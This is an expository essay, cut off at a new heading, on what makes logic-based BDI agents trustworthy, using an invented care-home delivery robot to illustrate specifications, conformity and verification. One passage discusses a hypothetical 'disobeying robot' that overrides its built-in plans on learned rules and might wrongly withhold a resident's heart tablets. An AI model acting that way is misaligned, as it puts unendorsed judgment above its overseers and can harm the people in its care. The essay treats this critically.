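# Trustworthiness of Logic-Based Software Agents: Doing What Is Expected Without Unwanted Behaviour

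## Logic-based agents: beliefs, goals, plans and the reasoning cycle

A software agent is a program that perceives events, pursues goals and chooses its own actions over time. A logic-based agent represents its beliefs, goals and plans in a language based on formal logic, and reasons over them to choose its next action. Researchers have been building such agents since the 1980s for tasks such as diagnosing faults on the space shuttle, managing telecommunications networks and sequencing aircraft approaching Sydney airport.

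People's welfare can depend on what such programs do, so Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, wants agents to be trustworthy, by which she means that users can rely on them to do what is expected, without unwanted behaviour or new behaviour that goes against the specification or the users' expectations. To judge whether logic helps with that, we need to know how such a program gets from a belief to an action.

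### Facts, rules and queries

Most of the notation comes from Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a collection of logical statements and running it means asking what follows from them. Three lines show nearly everything a reader needs:

```
charge(60).
can_travel :- charge(C), C > 25.
?- can_travel.
```

The first line states the fact that the battery is at 60 per cent. The second is a rule, with a head before the sign `:-` and a body after it. The sign means "if", the comma means "and", and the capital letter marks C as a variable, so the rule means "the robot can travel if its charge is some number C and C is greater than 25". The third line is a query. To answer it, Prolog finds a rule whose head matches the query and works through the body from left to right. The condition `charge(C)` matches the stored fact if C is 60, a kind of matching called unification. Since 60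 is greater than 25, the answer is yes.

Negation in Prolog can mislead because it treats missing information as a "no". The query `not asleep(weber)` succeeds whenever the program fails to prove `asleep(weber)`, so a program with no data about Mrs Weber treats her as awake.

### Belief, desire, intention

Facts and rules alone do not make a program an agent, because they don't describe what it is trying to do or has already decided to do. The usual way of describing these comes from a theory about people. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman rejected the view that to intend something is just to have certain desires and beliefs. "We are planning creatures", he wrote, who often settle in advance what they will do. His book, Bratman (1987), treats intentions as elements of partial plans of action. Someone who has decided to spend May in Lisbon no longer weighs up where to go. She now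 has to find a flight, and she will turn down an invitation to Oslo for the same month. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman writes more generally that prior plans settle questions about the future, pose problems of means, filter the possible solutions and guide action.

A person who adopts a plan has to meet certain demands, several of which are listed in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a later collection of Bratman's essays. She needs a special reason to give up the plan. It may start out sketchy, but she has to fill it in when the time comes. She must be able to carry out all her plans together, and they must make sense given what she believes about the world.

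This approach attracted engineers because it reduced the amount of reasoning an agent had to do. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed an architecture for agents with limited time and computing power, in which existing plans restrict further reasoning. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, illustrate the problem with a scheduler for landing aircraft. If it recomputed the whole landing sequence every time the wind shifted, it would risk further changes during the calculation and have less time to act. If it never reconsidered, it could persist with a sequence that the wind had already made impossible. Their solution is to store the chosen course of action as a separate part of the program's state, called the intention, and to reconsider it only when something significant has changed. In OASIS, the air-traffic system they had on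 trial at Sydney, the scheduling agent kept to its sequence until it believed that all aircraft had landed or no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time.

In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, an agent acts on what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed itself to doing. These terms do not imply that the agent has a mind. For Rao and Georgeff, a belief can be a variable, a database entry or a logical expression, as long as it represents the likely state of the environment and the program updates it after sensing.

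Rao and Georgeff had already given the model a logic in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991). They represent a world as a tree with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent could do one thing or another. An agent that lacks information cannot tell which of several such trees it is in, and the trees it considers possible are its belief-accessible worlds. The agent believes a statement φ at a given time, written BEL(φ), if φ is true at that time in every belief-accessible world. GOAL(φ) and INTEND(φ) are defined the same way over the goal worlds, which keep only the futures the agent wants, and the intention worlds, which keep only those it has committed itself to.

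Rao and Georgeff then connect the three sets. Every belief world must contain a goal world, and every goal world must contain an intention world, so an agent cannot adopt a goal it believes to be unachievable. They deliberately allow extra goal worlds that correspond to nothing the agent believes possible. In their example, an agent may believe that pain always accompanies a filling and intend the filling without intending the pain. This seems right as an account of intention, but it is a little awkward for someone looking for unwanted behaviour, because a side effect that the agent fully expects need not appear among its goals or intentions.

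The 1995 paper distinguishes three strategies for how firmly an agent keeps its intentions. A blindly committed agent refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops commitments accordingly, while an open-minded agent also lets changes in its desires override its commitments. Rao and Georgeff recommend no single strategy for all purposes and leave the choice to whoever builds the application.

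Rao and Georgeff hoped that the logic would let engineers specify and verify agents that show "all and only the desired behaviours", provided the engineers know how the environment changes and what behaviour they expect. But no practical agent runs by proving theorems in it. The proof procedures that the ideal architecture would need are not computable, as they admit, and even a weaker theorem prover could take an unbounded time while the environment changed. Their working systems keep only beliefs about the present, as plain facts without "or" or "if". Ready-made plans replace reasoning about the future, and an intention becomes a stack of such plans. Someone therefore has to show separately that a theorem about the ideal BDI agent also holds for the program.

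### A delivery robot

Take a robot that carries medicines and meals to residents' rooms in a care home. The robot is an invention for illustration, as are the home and its residents. Its program consists of three beliefs and three plans:

```
at(dock).
charge(60).
asleep(moreau).

P1: +!deliver(Item, R) : not asleep(R), charge(C), C > 25
      <- load(Item); go_to(R); hand_over(Item, R).

P2: +!deliver(Item, R) : true
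      <- report_deferral(Item, R).

P3: +battery_low : true
      <- go_to(dock); recharge.
```

The robot is at its dock, its battery stands at 60 per cent, and Mr Moreau is asleep. Bed sensors supply the information about sleep. The battery controller supplies the signal `battery_low` for as long as the charge is 25 per cent or less. (The home also holds the robot to three requirements, R1 to R3, which belong to its specification and not to this program.)

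Each plan has the three parts that Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020) describe as standard in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*. The trigger, before the colon, is the event that makes the plan worth considering. A plus sign marks an addition and an exclamation mark marks a goal, so `+!deliver(Item, R)` means that the robot has a new goal to deliver an item to resident R. The context, between the colon and the arrow, is the condition under which the robot may start the plan. The body, after the arrow, lists the steps. P1 delivers the item if the resident is awake and the charge exceeds 25 per cent, P2 reports a deferral otherwise, and P3 sends the robot back to the dock when the charge is low.

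Agent languages clearly resemble Prolog, as Fisher and Dennis note in *Verifiable Autonomy*, with the clauses of logic programming becoming the agent's plans. One large difference is that Prolog can try a rule, fail and backtrack as if nothing had happened. A robot that has handed over the soup cannot undo that in the same way, so agent languages limit backtracking wherever actions are involved.

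### The reasoning cycle

An interpreter, the program that runs the agent's program, repeats the same cycle for as long as the agent operates. Languages differ in the order and the detail. In the general version that Bordini and colleagues give as algorithms, it goes like this:

1. Perceive. The interpreter reads the sensors. Messages from people or other agents also arrive and may bring new goals.
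2. Update beliefs. It adds whatever the sensors report and the belief base lacks, removes whatever they have stopped reporting, and records each change as an event.
3. Select an event. Several may be waiting, and the interpreter takes one.
4. Find applicable plans. It first collects the relevant plans, whose triggers match the event, and keeps those whose contexts are true given the current beliefs.
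5. Adopt one. The chosen plan becomes a new intention, or goes on top of an existing one if the event was a subgoal of that intention.
6. Execute one step. The interpreter picks one of the current intentions and carries out its next step.

Suppose a nurse asks the robot to bring lunch to Mrs Weber. The sensors report nothing new, so the only event is `+!deliver(lunch, weber)`. P1 and P2 both match it, with Item standing for lunch and R for Weber. P3 does not match because it has a different trigger. The context of P1 is true because 60 is greater than 25 and the robot has no belief that Weber is asleep. The context of P2 is always true, so both plans are applicable. The interpreter chooses P1 because the programmer wrote it first. P1 becomes an intention, and the robot executes its first step, loading the tray.

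On the next pass the robot sets off for Weber's room. The reasoning cycle only issues the command, and ordinary control software steers the wheels. Fisher and Dennis compare this to the split between a pilot and an autopilot. The cycle continues during the drive, but the delivery is on hold until the drive ends. The robot then hands over the lunch, and the interpreter discards the intention because no steps remain. If the nurse had named Mr Moreau, P1 would have failed its context test, P2 would have been the only applicable plan, and she would have received a deferral notice within one cycle.

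The word "otherwise" in the description of P2 is accurate only because of the order in which the robot selects plans, which is easy to miss in the plans themselves. Bordini and colleagues assume that the programmer supplies the functions that select events, plans and intentions. A function that chose at random among applicable plans would make this robot defer lunches it could deliver.

The timing of the context test matters more. The interpreter checks `not asleep(R)` only when it adopts P1, so if Mrs Weber falls asleep while the robot is in the corridor, the robot still enters her room. Single-minded commitment would not help, because the robot can still deliver lunch while she sleeps. The programmer would have to add a second test at the door.

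A worse case can arise in step 2 if Mr Moreau's bed sensor breaks and stops reporting. The interpreter then removes `asleep(moreau)`, just as it would if he had woken up, and P1 becomes applicable to him. Every inference is correct by the rules of the language. Replacing `not asleep(R)` with `awake(R)` would fix this particular problem by requiring positive evidence that he is awake.

P3 raises a different problem. If `battery_low` arrives when the robot is halfway to Weber's room, the robot adopts a second intention, and both intentions need the wheels. Only the function that selects intentions determines which goes first. Bordini and colleagues use a low-battery robot to make a related criticism of this style of programming as a whole. A plan like P3 reacts to an event, but its purpose, keeping the charge above some threshold, is known only to the designer. Their extension ties every plan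 to an explicit goal and puts the reactions inside it.

### The main languages

The differences between the languages matter later mostly because they affect what one can prove about their programs. AgentSpeak(L), which Rao designed in the 1990s, reduces an earlier and larger system, the Procedural Reasoning System, to a small abstract language. The robot's plans follow its notation. Jason is a practical platform for an extended AgentSpeak, though some of its extensions lack a formal semantics, that is, an exact mathematical statement of what they do. GOAL explicitly describes the states an agent is trying to reach and has no separate structure for intentions. 3APL combines logic programming for queries with the loops and branches of conventional programming. Its first version also had rules for rewriting the agent's intentions at run time, which later versions dropped. Gwendolen's designers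 built it for verification with AJPF, a tool that searches through an agent program's possible behaviours. The Golog family is based on the situation calculus, a logic that represents a situation by the history of actions leading to it. DALI, from Costantini's group, has a semantics based on resolution, the proof method behind Prolog.

In the BDI languages among these, the developer normally writes all the plans in advance. The agent can choose among them and combine them, but it needs additional mechanisms to create new ones.

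### Runs, and what "always" means

A run is one possible sequence of the agent's states, events and actions. Weber's lunch is the beginning of one run. In another, she falls asleep at the wrong moment, and in a third, a laundry trolley blocks the corridor. The program and the environment together determine which runs are possible, and there are usually far too many to list.

Temporal logic can describe an agent's runs. "Always φ", written □φ, holds of a run if φ is true in every state from now on. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, holds if φ is true in at least one state, now or later. "Never φ" means "always not φ". For example, "never `charge(0)`" rules out any run in which the battery goes flat. "Eventually `at(dock)`" requires only that the robot be at its dock at some point.

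The operators can be combined, and their order affects the meaning. "Always eventually `at(dock)`" describes a robot that keeps returning to the dock, while "eventually always `at(dock)`" describes one that eventually parks there and never leaves. The purpose of P3 might be written as "always, if `battery_low`, then eventually `at(dock)`". This formula sets no deadline, so a run in which the robot takes a week to reach the dock still satisfies it.

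A property can hold in one run and fail in another, so Rao and Georgeff add two operators for the tree as a whole. A property is optional if it holds on at least one path into the future, and inevitable if it holds on all of them. The property that the robot eventually reaches its dock is optional as long as some route is open. It is not inevitable if the trolley stays in the corridor for good in even one possible run, however P3 is worded.

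A specification can also combine time with belief and goals. Fisher and Dennis give an example from a similar setting: if a patient is in danger, the patient believes with 95 per cent probability that within two minutes a helper robot will have the goal of assisting. A formula like this is partly about the world and partly about what an agent believes, and for the delivery robot, what is true and what it believes can differ. In the run with the broken bed sensor, the robot sets off for the room of a resident who is asleep, although it never sets off for the room of a resident it believes to be asleep.

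## What it means for an agent to be trustworthy

Whether the robot with the broken bed sensor did anything wrong depends on what the care home required of it. Mr Moreau's daughter would object that a machine drove up to her father's room while he slept. The programmer would answer that the robot never set off towards anyone it believed to be asleep. Judging whether the robot is trustworthy requires deciding which of them is right.

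Costantini defines a trustworthy agent as one that behaves as expected, without unwanted behaviour or new behaviour that violates the specification or the user's expectations. Unwanted behaviour includes anything improper, forbidden or unethical in the present context. An earlier definition, in *Trustworthiness and Safety for Intelligent Ethical Logical Agents via Interval Temporal Logic* (Costantini, De Gasperis and colleagues, 2018), was stricter in requiring the agent to do what people expect even during a malfunction, at least for high-priority goals, but looser in ruling out only unexpected behaviour that could do harm. A robot that hums outside bedrooms at night would probably meet the earlier definition but not the later one.

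Other researchers use "trustworthy" differently, and *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that the literature on autonomous systems has no unified definition. Costantini's definition is attractive because much of it can be turned into statements about an agent's runs, which one can prove or refute.

### The robot's requirements

The home's specification for the delivery robot contains three requirements:

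- R1: The robot eventually delivers every request it has accepted, or reports it as undeliverable.
- R2: The robot never enters a room whose resident it believes to be asleep.
- R3: The robot's charge never falls below 10 per cent while it is away from the dock.

In temporal logic they look like this, with Q standing for any request and R for any resident:

```
R1:  □( accepted(Q) → ◇( delivered(Q) ∨ reported(Q) ) )
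R2:  □¬( enters(R) ∧ BEL(asleep(R)) )
R3:  □( ¬at(dock) → charge ≥ 10 )
```

In a running program, BEL(asleep(R)) means only that the belief base contains `asleep(R)`. The robot accepts a request when it receives the goal to deliver. The home treats a deferral notice as a report that the item can't be delivered for now.

### Conformity

*Self-checking Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2012) describes the usual form of the verification problem as deciding whether a given property holds in every run of a given agent in a given environment. A single environment is too narrow for a home whose residents nap at varying times, so the definition here uses a class of environments. A program P conforms to a specification S over a class K of environments if, for every environment E in K, every run of P in E satisfies S.

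The environment is everything outside the program, including the corridors, the nurses' requests, the residents' sleep, the sensors and the motors. A description of K might be that no obstacle blocks a corridor for more than ten minutes, that the nurses send at most 40 requests a day, and that every bed sensor reports a change within a minute.

One bad run is enough to refute a claim of conformity. The robot's present program fails R2 in any class of environments where residents may fall asleep at any moment, because it has no second test at the door. It fails R1 if a laundry trolley can block the corridor permanently, because P1 has no step for reporting a failed journey and the robot waits without telling the nurse. The same program avoids both failures in a narrower class, where no bed sensor starts to report sleep during a delivery and every obstacle eventually moves. A buyer therefore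 learns very little from a claim of conformity that leaves out the class of environments, since a supplier can make almost any program conform by assuming easy enough conditions.

Conformity is also yes-or-no, which makes it a poor fit for some systems. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes a growing recognition that engineers cannot give binary assurances about systems that sample their outputs from a distribution. Such a system fails to conform if any possible run contains an unwanted output, however unlikely that run is. One could weaken the definition to "satisfies S with probability at least 0.999", but somebody would then have to supply the probabilities. The delivery robot's plans involve no sampling, but its sensors fail at random, so the exact definition suits its program better than the whole machine.

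### Liveness and safety

Costantini distinguishes two kinds of property that one might want to hold in every run. A liveness property requires that the agent eventually reaches some good state, and a safety property requires that it never enters some bad state. R1 is a liveness property, and R2 and R3 are safety properties. Roughly, doing what users expect is a liveness requirement, and avoiding unwanted behaviour is a safety requirement.

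The difference lies in what it takes to show a violation. If the robot rolls into Mrs Weber's room at 14:05 while believing her to be asleep, it violates R2 at that moment, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. A nurse who has waited three hours for a bowl of soup has reason to complain, but the robot has not violated R1, because it may still bring the soup in the fourth hour. With a deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property. "The robot delivers or reports every accepted request within 30 minutes" is violated once 30 minutes pass without a delivery or a report. Most of what nurses expect probably has a deadline of this kind, so expected behaviour corresponds only roughly to liveness.

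"Safety" is a technical term here and need not involve injury. For example, R3 is a safety property even though a flat battery in an empty corridor would injure nobody. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the term more closely to its everyday sense, for guarantees that a system never enters dangerous states.

A specification needs both kinds of requirement. If the programmer deletes all three plans, the robot never moves. It enters no room and never leaves its dock, so R2 and R3 hold in every run, whatever the environment does. Only R1 rules out this inactive robot. But a robot bound by R1 alone could wake every resident in the building and strand itself in the lift, as long as it eventually delivered the soup.

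If the programmer now restores only P2, the robot stays at its dock and answers each request with a deferral notice. It satisfies R1, which accepts a report in place of a delivery, and it satisfies R2 and R3 because it never moves. It therefore conforms to the whole specification in any environment where its messages get through, but it is useless. R1 has to allow reports because some deliveries are impossible, but the specification's writers overlooked the need to require that the robot try to deliver first.

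The ban on new behaviour has two parts. The part about the specification adds no requirement beyond conformity, because if every run satisfies S, no run contains new behaviour that violates S. It does point to a gap that a proof may leave open, since conformity is defined for a program P and an agent that learns does not keep the same program. Costantini models such an agent as a sequence of programs P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, in which events such as the adoption of a goal transform one program into the next. A proof about P₀ covers the later programs only if it accounts for every change the agent could make. The part about the user's expectations goes beyond conformity.

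### Specification and expectation

The ISO vocabulary that Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, adopt describes a specification as a detailed formulation that definitively describes a system so that people can develop or validate it. An expectation is whatever a user counts on, written down or not. The two can come apart in both directions:

| | The user accepts it | The user rejects it |
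|---|---|---|
| The specification permits it | The robot brings Mrs Weber her lunch while she is awake. | The robot drives in while a nurse is washing Mrs Weber. |
| The specification forbids it | The robot enters Mr Moreau's room while he sleeps, because a nurse at his bedside urgently needs a medicine. | The robot enters Mr Moreau's room while he sleeps, to deliver a newspaper. |

A robot that conforms does nothing in the bottom row, so the nurse at the bedside goes without her medicine. It can still interrupt Mrs Weber's wash or defer every lunch. In line with classic safety engineering, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the properties in the specification are desirable. Verification alone will not show the team that interrupting the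 wash is a problem.

Costantini names both standards. She says that an agent that forms a new goal through its contact with the environment must drop it if the designer did not specify it or the user does not approve of it. If the same rule applied to all behaviour, it would allow only one of the four examples, Mrs Weber's lunch.

The robot also has more than one user. The nurse wants prompt deliveries, Mrs Weber wants the robot to knock, and her son wants to know whether she ate. The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes settings with a single stakeholder from settings with several. Costantini's definition is exact where it refers to the specification, but designers can only approximate the part that refers to expectations. Making that part exact would mean defining a set U of all the runs that the users would accept and requiring every run to satisfy S and belong to U. Nobody can write U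 down, because people often discover what they expected only when it fails to happen. Designers can approximate it by finding out what users count on and adding that to the specification.

### Trust is in the eye of the nurse

*Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024) separates trust, which concerns how acceptable people find a system, from trustworthiness, which concerns how engineers design it to behave. The best-known account of trust in research on agents comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, a paper that Castelfranchi co-wrote, state it as four conditions under which one agent trusts another to perform an action in order to achieve a goal. Applied to a nurse who trusts the robot with Mrs Weber's lunch, they are:

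1. The nurse has the goal that Mrs Weber eats.
2. She believes that the robot is capable of handing over the lunch.
3. She believes that handing it over will achieve the goal. Herzig and colleagues call this the robot's power, and it fails if Mrs Weber cannot hold a spoon.
4. She believes that the robot intends to hand it over.

All four conditions describe the nurse's state of mind, so they could all be true while the robot's battery is dead. She could also distrust a robot that conforms perfectly. The fourth condition applies literally to a BDI agent, which stores its intentions, though it sounds strange for a machine. People can rely on a kettle without ascribing intentions to it, and *Principles of trust for MAS* treats reliance on objects and tools as the most basic form of trust, from which the social forms develop.

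In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue against reducing trust to a probability, which they say much of economics and game theory does. They imagine an anxious father who wants to know whether a certain boy is a danger to his daughter. He asks his son about the boy's character, education and morals rather than the probability of an assault, because an estimate of the risk has to rest on such facts. These facts also affect what one does about the risk. If the nurse learns only that 3 per cent of deliveries fail, she still doesn't know whether to charge the battery more often or replace the bed sensors.

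Herzig and colleagues also define a standing form of trust, which the nurse can have even at midnight, when she has no lunch to send. It consists mostly of beliefs of the form "from now on, whenever a certain condition holds, the robot can do this", with similar beliefs about the robot's power and intentions. The contents of these beliefs are claims about the robot that are true or false whatever she thinks. They look a lot like claims of conformity, with the condition corresponding to the class of environments.

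Castelfranchi and Falcone treat trust as a property of the person who trusts and trustworthiness as a property of the one who is trusted. In *A Computational Model of Trustworthiness*, Leeftink, Abbink Spaink and colleagues doubt that the two can be separated so cleanly, because somebody still has to attribute trustworthiness to the trustee, which makes it subjective and relational. In their model, an agent is competent for a task if its knowledge, skills and resources reach thresholds set by the trusting agent.

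The objection fails for conformity. People may disagree about whether a bridge will hold ten tonnes, but their disagreement doesn't affect whether it will. The objection does apply to the part of Costantini's definition that refers to expectations. A robot that stays out of bedrooms at night may be trustworthy for Mrs Weber, who wants to sleep undisturbed, but untrustworthy for a son who expected it to bring her medicine at any hour.

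### A good record, dependable parts, good purposes

People often judge an agent by its record, and *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) treats trustworthiness as a summary of an agent's past interactions and promises. In *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems*, Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on history alone. They give the example of an autonomous delivery vehicle that has completed its past deliveries but cannot complete the next one because its battery is low. They propose trusting an agent with a task only if one can verify that it intends to do the task and has the ability and knowledge to do it in the present setting. The record can still help narrow down the candidates. They add that people are bad at adjusting their trust to a record, citing studies in which people trusted robots too much after seeing them malfunction.

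Trustworthiness sounds almost the same as dependability, an older concept in engineering. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues use "dependability" as a generic term that covers reliability, availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. In *Dependability foundations*, a set of lecture slides based on that paper, a system is dependable if people can justifiably rely on the service it delivers, and it fails when it stops delivering the intended service. The justification can be statistical, and the slides mention a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ as a design target in avionics. All this applies to the delivery robot's motors, battery and software. Costantini is worried about an agent whose parts all work but which forms a goal that nobody intended, and a failure rate does not capture that very well.

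Trustworthiness in Costantini's sense is also narrower than being ethical or beneficial. By contrast, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines trustworthiness by four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Abeywickrama and colleagues call autonomous systems trustworthy when their design, engineering and operation generate positive outcomes and mitigate harmful ones. Suppose the robot always serves the rooms nearest the kitchen first, so that Mrs Weber, at the far end of the corridor, gets cold soup every day. It satisfies R1 to R3, but it is hardly fair. Costantini lists unethical conduct among the things an agent must avoid, but her methods are "agnostic" about ethical principles, which the designer supplies or the agent learns. A robot could also meet every requirement and expectation and still make the home lonelier, because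 the nurses now visit less often.

### Three hard cases

The robot with the broken bed sensor has no belief that Mr Moreau is asleep, so it enters his room and still satisfies R2. His daughter would prefer a requirement about the world itself, that the robot never enters the room of a sleeping resident. No program can guarantee that by itself because, as Costantini points out, an agent can describe the state of the world only in terms of its perceptions. The stronger requirement therefore holds only in environments where the sensors work. The programmer and the daughter are both right, but about different requirements, and the home has to choose one and say what it assumes about the sensors.

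A false belief in the other direction can do more damage. If the sensor sticks at "asleep", the robot defers all of Mr Moreau's meals. It satisfies R1, R2 and R3 throughout, but he goes hungry unless someone reads the notices and questions them.

The case also shows that an observer can't always tell from a robot's behaviour whether it has violated R2. If two robots enter the same room in the same minute and only one has `asleep(moreau)` in its belief base, only that one violates R2. Proving R2 therefore requires reasoning about the robot's beliefs. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* makes the general point that trustworthiness involves cognitive properties, which depend on how a system decides as well as on what it does.

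In the next case, the specification itself causes harm. A doctor has prescribed Mr Moreau a tablet that he must take at three in the morning. He is asleep, so R2 keeps the robot out. R1 allows it to send a deferral notice, but nobody is at the desk to read it.

Costantini uses two images to describe what her self-checking methods could do about unwanted behaviour. One is the "restraining bolt" from *Star Wars*, which limits a droid to behaviour its owners find acceptable. The other is a "disobeying robot", which can sometimes block behaviour its designers built in if that behaviour would break rules it has learned for the present context. Suppose the delivery robot has learned from the kitchen's messages that Mrs Weber must not eat nuts, and a nurse asks it to bring her walnut cake. P1 is applicable, but the robot refuses to carry it out and reports the cake as undeliverable. It has disobeyed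 one of its own plans and still satisfied R1. This kind of disobedience doesn't help Mr Moreau, because it lets the robot withhold an action, and he needs an action that R2 forbids.

Disobedience has its own risks, since the learned rule may be wrong. Costantini calls the results of learning unpredictable in general and potentially unreliable. A robot that infers from three grumpy mornings that Mrs Weber wants no visits before ten might hold back her heart tablets. Whether a disobedient agent is trustworthy depends on whether the user would endorse the rule it followed. Costantini's definition does not rank the specification and the user's expectations when they conflict. For a care home, it is probably safer to write an exception for urgent medicines into the specification, where staff can debate it beforehand, than to rely on the robot to infer it.

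Finally, a robot may have made no mistakes only because it has been lucky. Suppose it runs the present program, without a second test at the door, and so far nobody has fallen asleep while it was on its way. It is not trustworthy by the definition of conformity, because one of its possible runs violates R2, but an observer could not tell this from its record. If a robot errs on one delivery in a thousand, and the errors are independent, the chance that it completes its first thousand deliveries without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

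A robot can also conform by luck. A programmer might copy in a few lines that she does not understand and happen to remove every violation of R2. The program then conforms to R2, even though nobody has shown that it does. But the nurse does not yet have a good reason to rely on it, and the engineers' definition of dependability requires such a reason. Costantini's phrase, that agents "could be relied upon", could mean either that the agents conform or that people have good reason to rely on them. It seems best to treat conformity as a fact about the program and to ask separately what evidence the home has for it.

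### Writing down what people want

Mr Moreau's tablet and Mrs Weber's wash are both failures of the specification, a problem that much recent work on trustworthiness addresses. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that every technique for demonstrating trustworthiness, whether proof, testing or monitoring, needs a specification. Costantini, writing about checking agents while they run, quotes K. Y. Rozier's remark that specifying the requirements is the "biggest bottleneck".

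Part of the difficulty is that people write rules for other people. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the British Highway Code, which tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. A learner driver understands this well enough, but someone programming a car has to decide how many metres count as cutting in at a given speed and in given weather.

A further problem they identify for assistive robots, including those in care homes, is that the right behaviour depends on the person and changes over time. The robot has to use sparse, noisy sensor data to model what the person can do, believes and intends. This model goes out of date, suddenly, gradually or in a recurring pattern. After a hip operation, Mrs Weber may want the robot to bring everything to her bed. Six weeks later, she may be trying to walk to the dining room and resent the robot's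 help, although R1 to R3 would not have changed.

Existing procedures do not handle this well. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, most assume that engineers can define fixed requirements completely and precisely before the system starts work, and current standards and regulations make no allowance for systems whose functions change in use. The paper sets out research challenges without solving them, and deliberately postpones the question of how to formalise such specifications until researchers better understand what they should contain. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* adds to the task because it calls for engineers to consider sustainability and social and cultural norms as well. The home could write R2 as a single line of logic because "enters" and "believes asleep" correspond to things in the robot's program. But nothing in the program corresponds to Mrs Weber's autonomy,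 so before the home can require the robot to respect it, someone has to work out, preferably with her, which actions would violate it.

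## The argument for logic-based agent languages

Unlike Mrs Weber's autonomy, Mr Moreau's sleep has a line of its own in the delivery robot's program, `asleep(moreau)`, and a programmer can point to every plan that uses it. Correspondences like this are a large part of the case for writing agents in logic. Costantini claims that logic-based languages add clean semantics, readability and verifiability to what other approaches offer, along with explainability "by design", which she immediately softens with "(or almost)". Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

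1. The languages have a formal semantics, so the question of what a program will do has a definite answer.
2. Developers can therefore prove properties of the program.
3. People can read the program and compare it with what they meant.
4. Software can turn the derivation of a decision into an explanation of it.
5. Beliefs, goals and plans are explicit data, so a required property can mention them and the agent can inspect them.

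The premise about explicit beliefs is the strongest. The premises about semantics and proof need some correction to be true, and they are also true of many languages that nobody would call logic-based. Claims about readability are far more common than measurements of it.

### What a program means

A semantics for an agent language must specify which plans the agent may adopt at any moment. The delivery robot's interpreter checks for a matching trigger and a true context. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) defines a similar test in logical notation, except that a plan qualifies if its intended effect entails one of the agent's current goals. Anyone who applies such a test correctly to the same beliefs and goals will get the same set of applicable plans.

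But an interpreter runs the program, and interpreters do not always respect the logic that the notation suggests. Prolog is the obvious example. In logic, "A and B" means the same as "B and A", so these two rules should be interchangeable:

```
can_travel :- charge(C), C > 25.
can_travel :- C > 25, charge(C).
```

With the battery at 60 per cent, the first rule succeeds and the second stops with an error, because C has no value yet when Prolog reaches the comparison. Negation is worse, since it can give a wrong result without an error. The query `resident(R), not asleep(R)` finds a resident who is awake. If the programmer swaps the two conditions, Prolog first checks that nobody is asleep, so a single sleeping resident makes the whole query fail. The rule `next_to(X, Y) :- next_to(Y, X)` is a sensible statement about rooms, but it can make Prolog loop forever. Other features have no logical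 reading. The "cut", written `!`, discards alternatives that Prolog has not yet tried, and the commands `assert` and `retract` change the program while it runs.

One can repair the premise by defining a program's meaning as what the interpreter does with it, step by step. Costantini and her colleagues did this for DALI by formalising the language and its interpreter, and proving the interpreter correct with respect to DALI's procedural semantics, which describes how the resolution steps proceed. This restores the definite answer, but it also makes the order of the conditions part of the meaning, so someone who reads the rules as plain statements of logic may still misread them. A proof about an interpreter also does not cover the operating system and hardware underneath it. Work on this repair has not yet begun for the extensions of Jason that lack a formal semantics.

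### Proof

The "therefore" in the second premise is not justified, because a program can have a definite meaning without anyone having a method for finding it. Prolog can express any computation, so no procedure can decide for every Prolog program whether it stops. Developers get their proofs by restricting the problem to a limited set of beliefs, a fixed set of plans and stated assumptions about the environment. The delivery robot fits these restrictions fairly well, since it has few plans, a known list of residents and a battery reading in whole per cents.

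A harder objection is that none of this requires a logic-based language. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models*, point out that formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, are already widely used in aerospace, defence and cybersecurity. Very little of the software in those fields consists of beliefs and plans. A programmer could write the robot's battery controller in Dafny, an ordinary-looking language with a built-in verifier, and prove R3 there. Using a Prolog-like language also wouldn't remove the obstacles to formal methods that Zhang and colleagues list, such as steep learning curves and limited scalability.

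A BDI language makes certain proofs easier to state and harder to get wrong, although they are also possible for conventional programs. One example is R2, the requirement that the robot never enters a room whose resident it believes to be asleep. To prove R2 for a conventional program, someone first has to decide which variables count as beliefs, when the program updates them and which function call counts as a decision to enter. A mistake in any of these choices can lead to proving the wrong thing. The designers of a BDI language have already made these choices for every program written in it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes how this works in Gwendolen. Its verification tool, AJPF, accepts properties in a temporal logic with an extra operator for "the agent believes", so a developer can check directly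 whether a robot will eventually believe that it has reached its destination. AJPF also checks the code that the agent will run, so nobody has to trust a hand-made model of it.

### Reading the rules

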